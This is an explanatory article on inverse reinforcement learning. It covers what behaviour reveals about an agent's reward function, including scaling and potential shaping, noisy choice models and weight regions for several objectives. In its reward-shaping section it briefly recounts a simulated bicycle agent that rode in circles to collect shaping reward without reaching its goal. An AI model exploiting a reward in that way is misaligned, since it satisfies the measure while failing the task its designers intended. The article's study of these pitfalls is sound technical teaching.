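# Reward scale and objective weights: what behaviour can and cannot show about an agent's values

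## What does it mean to infer an agent's values from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with observed behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

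Economists have worked on much the same problem for decades under other names. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some examples. A labour economist observes which job offers workers accept and wants to know the preferences behind those choices. A health researcher has records of physicians' treatment decisions and wants to know how much risk the physicians will accept for how much benefit. The data in these cases include situations and choices but no rewards, so the researcher has to infer the rewards.

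This literature uses "values" narrowly, to mean an agent's reward function. That assumes a reward function can capture what the agent values, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to their own earlier examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express. Even if the agent does have a reward function, it is difficult to infer because many different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

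### States, actions and returns

Suppose a computer drives a van around a town to deliver parcels. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here that means which junction the van is at, how much charge it has, and whether the parcel is still aboard. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, since there may be a queue on the street. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each of these steps. For example, it might give −1 for every street the van drives and +10 for handing over the parcel. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process.

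Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to total them is to count later ones for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so the *return* is

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a van that drives two streets and then delivers has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If it drives three streets first, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. When chance affects the outcome, we use the expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen.

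A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state. For example, a van's policy might include "At the depot, turn left; at the bridge, go straight on." The *value of an action*, usually written Q, is the expected return from taking that action now and following some policy from then on. Turning left at the depot, which starts the two-street journey, has a value of 6.2, and turning right, which starts the three-street one, has a value of 4.58, provided the van takes the best actions available afterwards. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. There is always at least one, and more than one when actions tie for the highest value.

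A policy covers every state, including states the agent never reaches. If a van always turns left at the depot, its policy still includes a rule for the streets on the right, but no observer will see that rule used. Skalse and Abate therefore use a slightly stricter definition of optimality, which requires the best action even in states that the agent visits with probability zero. In most of the theory, the observer knows the entire policy, which no real observer does.

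### Copying an agent and learning what it wants

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They had two uses in mind, which have very different requirements: acquiring a skill from somebody who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing.

A program can copy an expert without using a reward function. In behaviour cloning, it records what the expert did in each state and does the same, but this works poorly in states the expert never met. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. A learner can either mimic the turns or look for the features that make those routes good, and knowing the features can help it choose a route on an unfamiliar street. This is why people infer rewards even when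 they only want a good copy.

The standard demonstration is Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their example is motorway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, a preference for one lane and so on. They remark that they can drive competently but could not write down the reward function for driving well. So they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · φ, where φ lists the features of the current state and w lists the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy.

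This algebra is why a copy can perform nearly as well as the expert without the right reward. If the distance between the copy's list of feature totals and the expert's is at most ε, then the copy's return is within ε of the expert's for *every* weight vector of length one or less. That includes the true weights, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify them. It looks for weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by as wide a margin as possible, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The weights it tries are only a means of finding policies, and Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the expert's reward.

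Their experiment shows how far reproducing an agent's behaviour can be from identifying its values. One of the authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of which involved hitting other cars on purpose, and the algorithm produced a recognisable copy every time. In one style the driver kept to the verge on the right and came back onto the road to hit cars in the right-hand lane. Driver and copy both spent a little over 70% of the time on the verge, yet the copy's weights put the right-hand lane slightly above the verge, 0.0590 against 0.0564. Ten further weights, on the distance to the nearest car, also shaped the driving, so reading the first two weights alone as the driver's preference between lane and verge would get that preference backwards.

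Inferring a reward can be useful at a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of 110 million Google Maps trips that estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. A mistaken reward function would have produced the same improvement if it had led to the same routes.

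When the goal is to learn what an agent wants, a wrong reward function is still wrong even if it reproduces the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate likewise say that inferred preferences can differ from the demonstrator's in a tool for imitation, but not in a tool for understanding the demonstrator. Some people, most prominently Russell, have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, writing about this second kind of tool, point out that nobody observes those values directly, so the inference can only be checked against more behaviour.

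Predictive accuracy is a poor check on whether a model has identified what a person cares about. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person simply enjoys boring tasks would predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, but it would miss the goal they were working towards.

The distinction blurs when a copy has to work in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a cloned policy is tied to its original environment, while a reward function can in principle be transferred to another. Economists need a similar kind of transfer when they predict the effect of an untried government policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily,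 with little variation over the years to learn from. How Danes buy cars under the existing tax is a poor guide to how they would buy them under a low one. An estimate of what they want from a car is a better guide, but only if it is accurate about the preferences that matter under the new tax.

### What unlimited data could settle

An observer can fail to find the reward function for two quite separate reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

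An observer may be unable to infer a van's reward function from its driving for two reasons. The first is a shortage of data. Someone who has watched the van for only an afternoon doesn't know how it behaves at night, but can find out by watching at night. The second is that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour wherever the van has been observed. Suppose the van always avoids the hill road, which is also the only noisy road in town. Its reward function may penalise hills, noise or both. Ten more years of observation in this town won't show which, though one day in a town with a quiet hill might.

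*Identifiability* concerns only the second kind of failure. A reward function is identifiable from a source of data if an unlimited supply of that data would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define this in terms of the data each reward function would produce. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of it can tell them apart. Kang points out that this is a property of the model, not a defect in the estimation method, so a better algorithm doesn't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation to Russell, who noted in 1998, before the first algorithms for inferring rewards existed, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

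A reward function, together with the workings of the environment, determines a policy. Rawat and Rust ask whether this calculation can be run backwards, from the policy to the reward function. Counting suggests that it can't. In a town with 100 states and three actions in each, a policy that assigns a probability to each action contains 200 free numbers, two for each state, because the three probabilities must add up to one. A reward function with one number for each action in each state contains 300. Even an observer who knew every probability exactly would have only 200 facts to determine 300 unknowns.

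Villin and colleagues examine both kinds of failure together by asking how much an agent's policy changes when the reward function shifts slightly in some direction. If the policy changes a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that part of the reward. If it changes only slightly, the observer needs many. If it doesn't change at all, no number of demonstrations is enough.

Even unlimited data can only narrow an agent's reward function down to the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour. If the agent's policy is optimal, this set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell called the abundance of such solutions degeneracy and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among them.

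The candidate reward functions usually have much in common, though, so it is more useful to say what kind of change turns one into another. A photograph of an unfamiliar building with nothing of known size in it shows the building's proportions but not its height, so it identifies the building up to scale. Similarly, a reward function is *identifiable up to* a transformation when unlimited data determines everything about it except changes of that kind. Skalse and colleagues treat the remaining ambiguity as harmless for a given application if all the candidates lead to the same result there, in which case the observer can use any of them.

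### Agents that make mistakes

Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour requires an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour, which researchers call a behavioural model. The simplest is that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always takes the best action. This model does not describe people accurately. Different people do different things in the same situation, as does the same person on different days, and the model gives such data a probability of zero.

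The usual repair is the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which can take any action but takes better ones more often. In state s it picks action a with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent. The number β, the *inverse temperature*, is a measure of reliability. At the depot, where left had a value of 6.2 and right 4.58, an agent with β = 1 turns left about 83% of the time. With β = 0.1 it is hardly better than a coin toss, at 54%, and with β = 3 it turns left 99 times in 100.

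Economists derive the same formula for a one-off choice by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes but has private reasons that vary from one occasion to the next. The observer can't see these reasons, so the choices look noisy. If the reasons follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula above. The formula therefore fits both an agent that errs and one that never does, and an observer who has only the choices cannot tell which it is. No one believes that people follow the formula exactly. Skalse and Abate think it practically impossible for a simple model to capture how human preferences lead to human behaviour, and treat the standard models as approximations that may or may not be good enough.

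### Three routes

A small example without noise raises the main question. A delivery agent has two objectives, speed and safety, and can take one of three routes. Each route has an expected return in each objective. As in Abbeel and Ng's driving problem, the route's score is the sum of these returns, each multiplied by its weight in a vector w. The agent's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and it always takes the route with the highest score.

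| Route | Speed | Safety | Score with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cautious | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The agent takes the Balanced route. Suppose an observer knows the speed and safety figures for all three routes and knows that the agent never makes a mistake, but doesn't know the weights. Economists and biologists have far less to work with. The observer sees the agent take Balanced every day for a year, but learns nothing more about the weights after the first day, because an agent with fixed weights and no noise makes the same choice every time.

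The agent does value speed and safety equally, but an observer can't infer this from seeing it take the Balanced route, because many unequal pairs of weights would have led to the same choice. Weights of (1, 1) would have too, so the choice doesn't reveal the scale of the weights either.

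## Why does multiplying a reward by a positive number leave the best behaviour unchanged?

An agent with weights (1, 1) takes the Balanced route, just as an agent with weights (0.5, 0.5) does. Doubling both weights doubles the scores of the three routes, from 6, 7 and 6 to 12, 14 and 12, so the Balanced route still scores highest. The same argument applies to agents that act over many steps in an uncertain world.

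### The proof

Start with a single journey, on which the agent receives rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. If we multiply every reward by the same number c, the return becomes

$$cR_0 + \gamma cR_1 + \gamma^2 cR_2 + \dots = c\,(R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots) = cG$$

A policy's score, J, is its expected return:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid \pi)\, G_R(\xi)$$

Here π is the policy, ξ is one possible journey and P(ξ | π) is how likely that journey is. The probabilities depend on what the policy does and on how the town works, such as how often a street has a queue. They don't depend on the reward function. Multiplying R by c therefore changes only the returns, and c comes out in front of the sum:

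$$J_{cR}(\pi) = c\,J_R(\pi)$$

The gap between any two policies is also multiplied by c. If c is positive, the gap keeps its sign, so the better policy stays better. Since this is true of every pair, scaling preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which one is best.

Skalse and Abate split the calculation into two stages. The first stage counts how often a policy takes each kind of step, with later steps counting for less. With γ = 0.9, a van that drives two streets and then delivers has a count of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for streets and 0.81 for deliveries. The second stage multiplies each count by its reward and adds the results, which gives 1.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, as before. The counts describe the behaviour, and the reward function enters only at the second stage, so multiplying every reward by c multiplies the total by c. In mathematical terms, expected return is linear in R.

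The proof compares fixed policies. It doesn't cover how a learning algorithm goes about finding a good one, and scale can matter there.

### Zero and negative multipliers

The multiplier has to be positive. The table shows three of the van's policies under four versions of its reward function, again with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | R | 10R | 0 × R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive two streets, then deliver | 6.2 | 62 | 0 | −6.2 |
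| Drive three streets, then deliver | 4.58 | 45.8 | 0 | −4.58 |
| Drive forever, never deliver | −10 | −100 | 0 | 10 |

With c = 0 every policy scores zero and so is optimal, which is why the feasible reward set always includes the zero reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is a problem for inference algorithms. An agent whose reward is zero everywhere may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real goal would do. An algorithm that always recognised the zero-reward agent would have to answer "zero" for that behaviour, and would then be wrong about the agent with the goal. Further experiments don't help, even in other environments. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward function is not constant.

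A negative c of any size reverses the ranking. Under −R, the van's best policy is to burn charge forever with the parcel on board. Skalse and Abate point out that a tiny positive multiple of R and an equally tiny negative one rank all policies in opposite orders, although the two reward functions are almost the same numerically. R and 1,000R differ greatly in value but rank all policies identically. Subtracting one reward function from another is therefore a bad way to measure how differently they rank policies. The reversal also means that an observer who wants to rule out −R has to assume that the agent is trying to do well.

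### Why other increasing functions can fail

Taking the square root of a set of positive numbers keeps their order, so, like doubling, it doesn't change the best choice when the outcomes are certain. Uncertainty can make the two differ. Suppose the van can take either the ring road, which always gives a return of 4, or the bridge, which is equally likely to be open, giving 10, or closed, giving 0.

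| Version of the return | Ring road | Bridge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | Bridge |
| Multiplied by 3 | 12 | ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 | Bridge |
| Square root | 2 | ½ × 3.16 + ½ × 0 = 1.58 | Ring road |

The square root keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but it shrinks the distance from 4 to 10 much more than the distance from 0 to 4, which makes the gamble less attractive. This is why Skalse and colleagues warn that ranking journeys from best to worst isn't enough to work out the best policy when the environment involves chance.

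If we transform the reward for each step instead of the total, the best choice can change even when nothing is random. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 9 is better than two rewards of 4 in a row, which are worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. After we take the square root of each reward, the single reward is worth 3 and the pair is worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so the pair is better.

### Adding a constant

In a task that never ends, adding the same number c to every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A reward of c at every step has a return of c/(1 − γ) (blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, 2020). With γ = 0.9, an extra 2 per step adds 20 to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

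This argument fails if the agent can end the task. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 per step until it finds the way out, and nothing after that. Leaving in three steps gives it −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, while wandering forever gives it −10, so it should leave as fast as it can. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, the robot gets +1 per step in the maze. Leaving in three steps then gives it 2.71 and staying forever gives it 10, so it should now stay.

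Policies that last more steps collect more of the per-step bonus, so a large enough bonus can change which policy is best. With an extra 2 per step, the van's best policy is still to deliver after two streets, which scores 11.62, while driving forever scores 10. With an extra 3 per step, delivering scores 14.33 and driving forever scores 20, so the van's best policy is never to deliver.

We can fix this by treating the end of the task as a state in which the agent stays forever, and adding the constant to the reward there too. The robot that leaves after three steps then scores −2.71 + 20 = 17.29, and the one that wanders forever scores −10 + 20 = 10, so leaving is better again.

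### Potential shaping

Attempts to help agents learn faster led to a larger family of changes that leave the best behaviour unchanged. If the only reward is at the end of a long journey, a learning algorithm may take a long time to find it by chance, so programmers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

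In Klassen's toy version, each move gives a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Going forward one place and back therefore earns 3 − 2 = 1, and without discounting the bicycle can collect any amount of reward by repeating this loop. Subtracting 3 whenever the bicycle moves back fixes this, because the loop then earns −2.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′, add

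$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The potentials can be any numbers whatsoever. To see why they don't affect the ranking of policies, write out what the additions contribute to the return over the first three moves:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2\,[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third. What remains is −Φ(s₀) + γ³Φ(s₃). After N moves it is

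$$-\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)$$

This is a telescoping sum, meaning that its middle terms cancel. In an endless task, the last term shrinks to zero as N grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount.

If we give the depot a potential of 4, the next two junctions on the van's two-street journey 5 and 8, and the completed delivery 0, the three rewards change from −1, −1 and 10 to −0.5, 1.2 and 2. The new return is −0.5 + 1.08 + 1.62 = 2.2, which is 4 less than the original 6.2. The return of the three-street journey also falls by 4, to 0.58, whatever potentials we give the junctions along it. As Klassen notes, the shift is the same for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy is still nearly optimal after shaping.

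Shaping can change the best behaviour if the potential isn't zero where a run ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, looks at tasks that stop after N moves, where the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish and depends on where the agent finishes. In his example, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops solves the problem, including when the programmer cuts the run off after a fixed number of steps.

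Adding a constant is a special case of shaping. If every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), each move earns an extra γΦ − Φ = c. For c = 2 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −20. In the maze, the state after the exit must have a potential of 0, so the robot's last move earns an extra 20 instead of 2. The difference of 18 equals the discounted value of all the later payments of 2 that the robot gives up by leaving.

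Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged without further assumptions about the environment. A single known environment allows a little more freedom. Skalse and Abate showed that two reward functions rank all policies identically there if and only if you can turn one into the other by shaping, positive scaling and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if a street has a queue half the time, a reward of −1 in both cases is equivalent to 0 when the street is clear and −2 when there is a queue.

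Unlike scaling, shaping depends on the discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate give an example with a state that the agent can visit on its way or skip. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for entering this state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.9, the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.8, the detour gains 90 − 80 = 10, which may be enough to change the agent's choice. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best behaviour unchanged under either discount factor.

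### The same result in utility theory

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a similar limit on what choices reveal. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences never run in a circle. They also assumed that small enough changes in the probabilities don't overturn a clear preference, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Such an agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that this utility function is "unique up to positive affine transformation". Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding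 a constant to all of them preserves the agent's ranking of lotteries, but any other change can alter it.

LessWrong's *utility function* uses ice cream to illustrate what stays the same when utilities are rescaled or shifted. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0, 5 and 8 fit this description, and so do 0, 10 and 16, or 5, 10 and 13. We can check the ratio by offering gambles, but no gamble can show whether chocolate is worth 8 or 16. An agent with any of these utilities is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 5-in-8 chance of chocolate with no ice cream otherwise.

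Skalse and colleagues proved the counterpart for rewards, where the outcomes are whole journeys and the return is the utility. An agent's preferences between all lotteries over journeys determine its reward function up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and arbitrary changes to moves that the agent can never reach. Scaling multiplies the returns by a positive number and shaping adds a constant to them, which are the two changes that utility theory allows.

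The condition on starting states is needed because a lottery can compare journeys from different depots. If the depots had different potentials, shaping would change the total reward of one journey relative to the other. A van that doesn't choose its depot never faces that comparison, so its driving can't reveal the change. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that not every lottery over journeys corresponds to a policy in a given environment. Asking an agent about lotteries can therefore reveal preferences that watching it act would not.

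### Is the ambiguity only a choice of units?

Amin and Singh ask what an observer could learn by watching an optimal agent in every possible environment with the same states. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if both have the same optimal policies in all of these environments, whatever the available actions, their effects and the discount factor. They prove that R and αR + c are behaviourally equivalent for every positive α and every constant c. Adding c doesn't change which policies are optimal because the environments never end. Their reward functions assign a number to each state, not to each move, so adding a constant is the only potential shaping they allow.

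The converse has also been proved, so multiplying a reward function by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that no experiment can detect. The proof uses reward functions rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and a constant reward function becomes zero everywhere. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when they are identical after rescaling.

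If two agents' rewards still differ after both are rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the agents will behave differently in some environment. Suppose they agree on which states are best and worst, but a third state is worth 0.4 to one agent and 0.6 to the other. As in the ice-cream test, we can offer both agents a choice between the third state for certain and a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each agent, so the first takes the gamble and the second takes the certain state.

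Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that remains after all such tests *representational unidentifiability*, and regard it as superficial. In their view, R and αR + c are the same account of what the agent wants in different units, and an agent has no reason to care whether its reward is in dollars or cents. This is convincing for a single agent that always acts optimally, but the unit matters once somebody adds that agent's reward to another's.

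Their second category, *experimental unidentifiability*, is the kind of ambiguity in the noisy hill road example, which we could resolve by watching the van in a different town.

The delivery agent's weights are ambiguous in both ways. Doubling the original weights of (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) only changes the unit, so no set of routes could distinguish the two. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) also favour the Balanced route, which scores 7 to the Fast route's 6.8, but they give speed more weight relative to safety, and a different set of routes could reveal that difference.

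## Which weightings of several objectives produce the same behaviour?

With k objectives instead of the delivery agent's two, the weighted score is

$$w \cdot V = w_1V_1 + w_2V_2 + \dots + w_kV_k$$

where V lists a policy's expected return in each objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such linear weighting by far the most popular way to combine objectives in problems of this kind. Part of its appeal is that it makes no difference whether we apply the weights to the rewards at each step or to the totals at the end. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, a problem with known weights therefore becomes an ordinary one with a single reward function.

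In one of their examples, the weights are prices. A company mines several minerals, V lists the kilos it expects of each, and w lists the price per kilo, so the score is an amount of money. Doubling every price doesn't change the best place to dig, just as doubling the delivery agent's weights didn't change its route. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice, and k weights have k − 1 independent ratios, so three objectives have two.

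The usual convention is to consider only non-negative weights that sum to one. Another is to fix one weight at 1, as Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) do in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*. Their robot drives around a factory where a user has marked areas to avoid. It minimises its travel time plus a penalty for the marked areas it crosses. Since time has a weight of 1, the other weights are in units of time. If the user prefers a 40-second path that crosses an area once to a 70-second path that avoids it, the penalty for that area is at most 30 seconds.

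### The weights behind one choice

If the delivery agent gives speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, its three routes have the following scores.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Score | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w | w is 0.625 or more |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | w is between 0.375 and 0.625 |
| Cautious | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w | w is 0.375 or less |

The limits on the trade-off ratio come from the agent's other options. Switching from Balanced to Fast gains 3 units of speed and loses 5 of safety, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of speed is worth more than 5/3, or about 1.67, units of safety. Switching to Cautious gains 3 units of safety and loses 5 of speed, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of speed is worth less than 3/5, or 0.6, units of safety. Even with the scale removed, an observer who sees the agent choose Balanced can only place the ratio between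 0.6 and 1.67. The true ratio is 1, but the agent would also choose Balanced if it were 0.7 or 1.5.

If the agent had taken Cautious, the observer could have concluded only that safety was worth at least 1.67 times as much to it as speed. Safety might have been worth a million times as much. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning for automated vehicles, gives a similar example. A planner chooses two numbers between 0 and 10, and earns 2 for each unit of the first and 1 for each unit of the second. It pays a penalty w₁ for each unit by which their sum exceeds 8, and w₂ for each unit by which the first exceeds 3. The choice (3, 5) breaks neither rule, and it is optimal whenever both penalties are at least 1. Penalties of 2 and 2 therefore give the same behaviour as 1,000 and 2, so watching an agent that never breaks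 a rule gives only a lower limit on how much the rule is worth to it.

### Weight regions

The weight region of a policy π contains all the weight vectors under which π is optimal:

$$W(\pi) = \{\, w : w \cdot V^{\pi} \ge w \cdot V^{\pi'} \text{ for every other policy } \pi' \,\}$$

Each rival policy adds one linear inequality, and the region is the set of weights that satisfy all of them. With two objectives, the weights that sum to one form a line segment, and each inequality cuts off one end. With three, they form a triangle, and each inequality cuts it along a straight line.

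The region of weights that select a given policy is always convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A policy's score under a weighted average of two weight vectors is the same weighted average of its scores under each, so a policy that outscores another under both vectors also outscores it under the average. If weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on speed both select Balanced, a weight of 0.5 does too.

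*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) collects and proves several further properties that researchers had long treated as common knowledge. Together the regions cover the whole weight set, because every weight vector has at least one best option. Where the regions of two options meet, they share a face, on which the options tie. Balanced and Cautious meet at w = 0.375, where both score 7.

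The same geometry applies to an agent that makes many decisions in a row. In Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, the possible lists of expected returns form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner comes from a policy with no randomness. On the Pareto front, where no return can be raised without lowering another, neighbouring corners almost always come from policies that differ in only one state. If a van's owner gradually raises the weight on safety, the van's driving will stay exactly the same for a while and then usually change at a single junction.

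A *convex coverage set* is a collection of policies that includes at least one optimal policy for every weight vector. For the delivery agent, Fast, Balanced and Cautious form such a set. Roijers and colleagues recommend computing one when the weights aren't known in advance. The mining company can compute the set once and then pick from it each morning when the new prices arrive. The set can leave out policies that only ever tie for best, such as the infinitely many random mixtures of Balanced and Cautious, which all score 7 at w = 0.375.

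Wilde and colleagues call a weight region an equivalence region. Their robot learns by asking the user to compare paths, and each answer divides the possible weights with one straight cut. In related work, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) describes an algorithm that stops when all the weights still consistent with the answers produce the same path. The robot then has the path the user wants, but the user's weights could still be anywhere in the region.

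Choices between different options would narrow the range further. Suppose the delivery agent has to choose between routes with speed and safety figures of (9, 4) and (5, 7). If it takes the first route, 4 units of speed are worth at least 3 of safety, so the ratio is at least 0.75. Together with the earlier choice of Balanced, this puts the ratio between 0.75 and 1.67.

### A route that no weights select

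Suppose the town opens a fourth route, Riverside, with a speed of 5 and a safety of 8. Balanced and Fast are less safe than Riverside, and Cautious is slower, so Riverside is on the *Pareto front*. An option is on the Pareto front if no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Yet Riverside's weight region is empty, so no agent that uses a weighted sum will choose it. Its score is 8 − 3w, which beats Balanced only if w is below 1/3 and Cautious only if w is above 0.4, and no weight meets both conditions. Riverside comes closest at w = 0.375, where it scores 6.875 and the other two score 7.

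A mixture of other routes explains the gap. An agent that takes Balanced on five days out of eight and Cautious on the other three, in random order, averages 5.125 for speed and 8.125 for safety, both better than Riverside. Since the mixture's score is an average of the scores of Balanced and Cautious, at least one of them must score at least as high as the mixture, and so higher than Riverside, whatever the weights.

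Alternation can have the same effect without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) gives a return of (10, 10), while alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives about (15.8, 14.2).

If an agent may mix policies, it can match or beat any other policy on every objective by mixing policies from a convex coverage set. But mixing isn't always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues note that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. In such cases an option like Riverside may be the best available compromise, and a search over weights will miss it.

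### Changing the units of one objective

Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't affect the decision, but rescaling a single objective can. For example, if someone starts recording safety in units a tenth of the size and leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5), every safety figure becomes ten times larger and the decision can change.

| Route | Speed | Safety in finer units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
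| Fast | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Balanced | 7 | 70 | 38.5 |
| Cautious | 2 | 100 | 51 |

Cautious now wins, although the routes are as safe as before. The equal weights now make a tenth of an old unit of safety worth as much as one unit of speed. To get the original behaviour back, we divide the safety weight by ten, which gives (0.5, 0.05), or about (0.91, 0.09) if the weights must sum to one. Someone who read those numbers without the units might conclude that the agent hardly cares about safety.

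*OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues errors in optimisation models, warns against giving equal weights to a cost in money and emissions in tons, and against confusing a weight that expresses importance with one that converts units. Li and colleagues note that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the total even with a small weight.

Changing the units also changes how precise an observer's knowledge appears. In the original units, Balanced is optimal for a quarter of the possible values of w. In the finer units, it is optimal from 0.857 to 0.943, less than 9% of the possible values. The observer has learned nothing extra, and the largest possible trade-off ratio is still about 2.8 times the smallest. The share of the weight set that fits the behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how much an observer knows.

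A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that its worst value becomes 0 and its best becomes 1, but the result then depends on which options are on the list. With the original three routes, speed and safety both run from 2 to 10, so rescaling makes no difference and equal weights select Balanced. Adding a reckless route with a speed of 10 and a safety of −30 widens the safety range from 8 units to 40, so each unit of safety counts for a fifth as much as before. With equal weights, Fast now scores 0.9 and Balanced 0.775, so adding a route that no sensible agent would take has changed the choice from Balanced to Fast.

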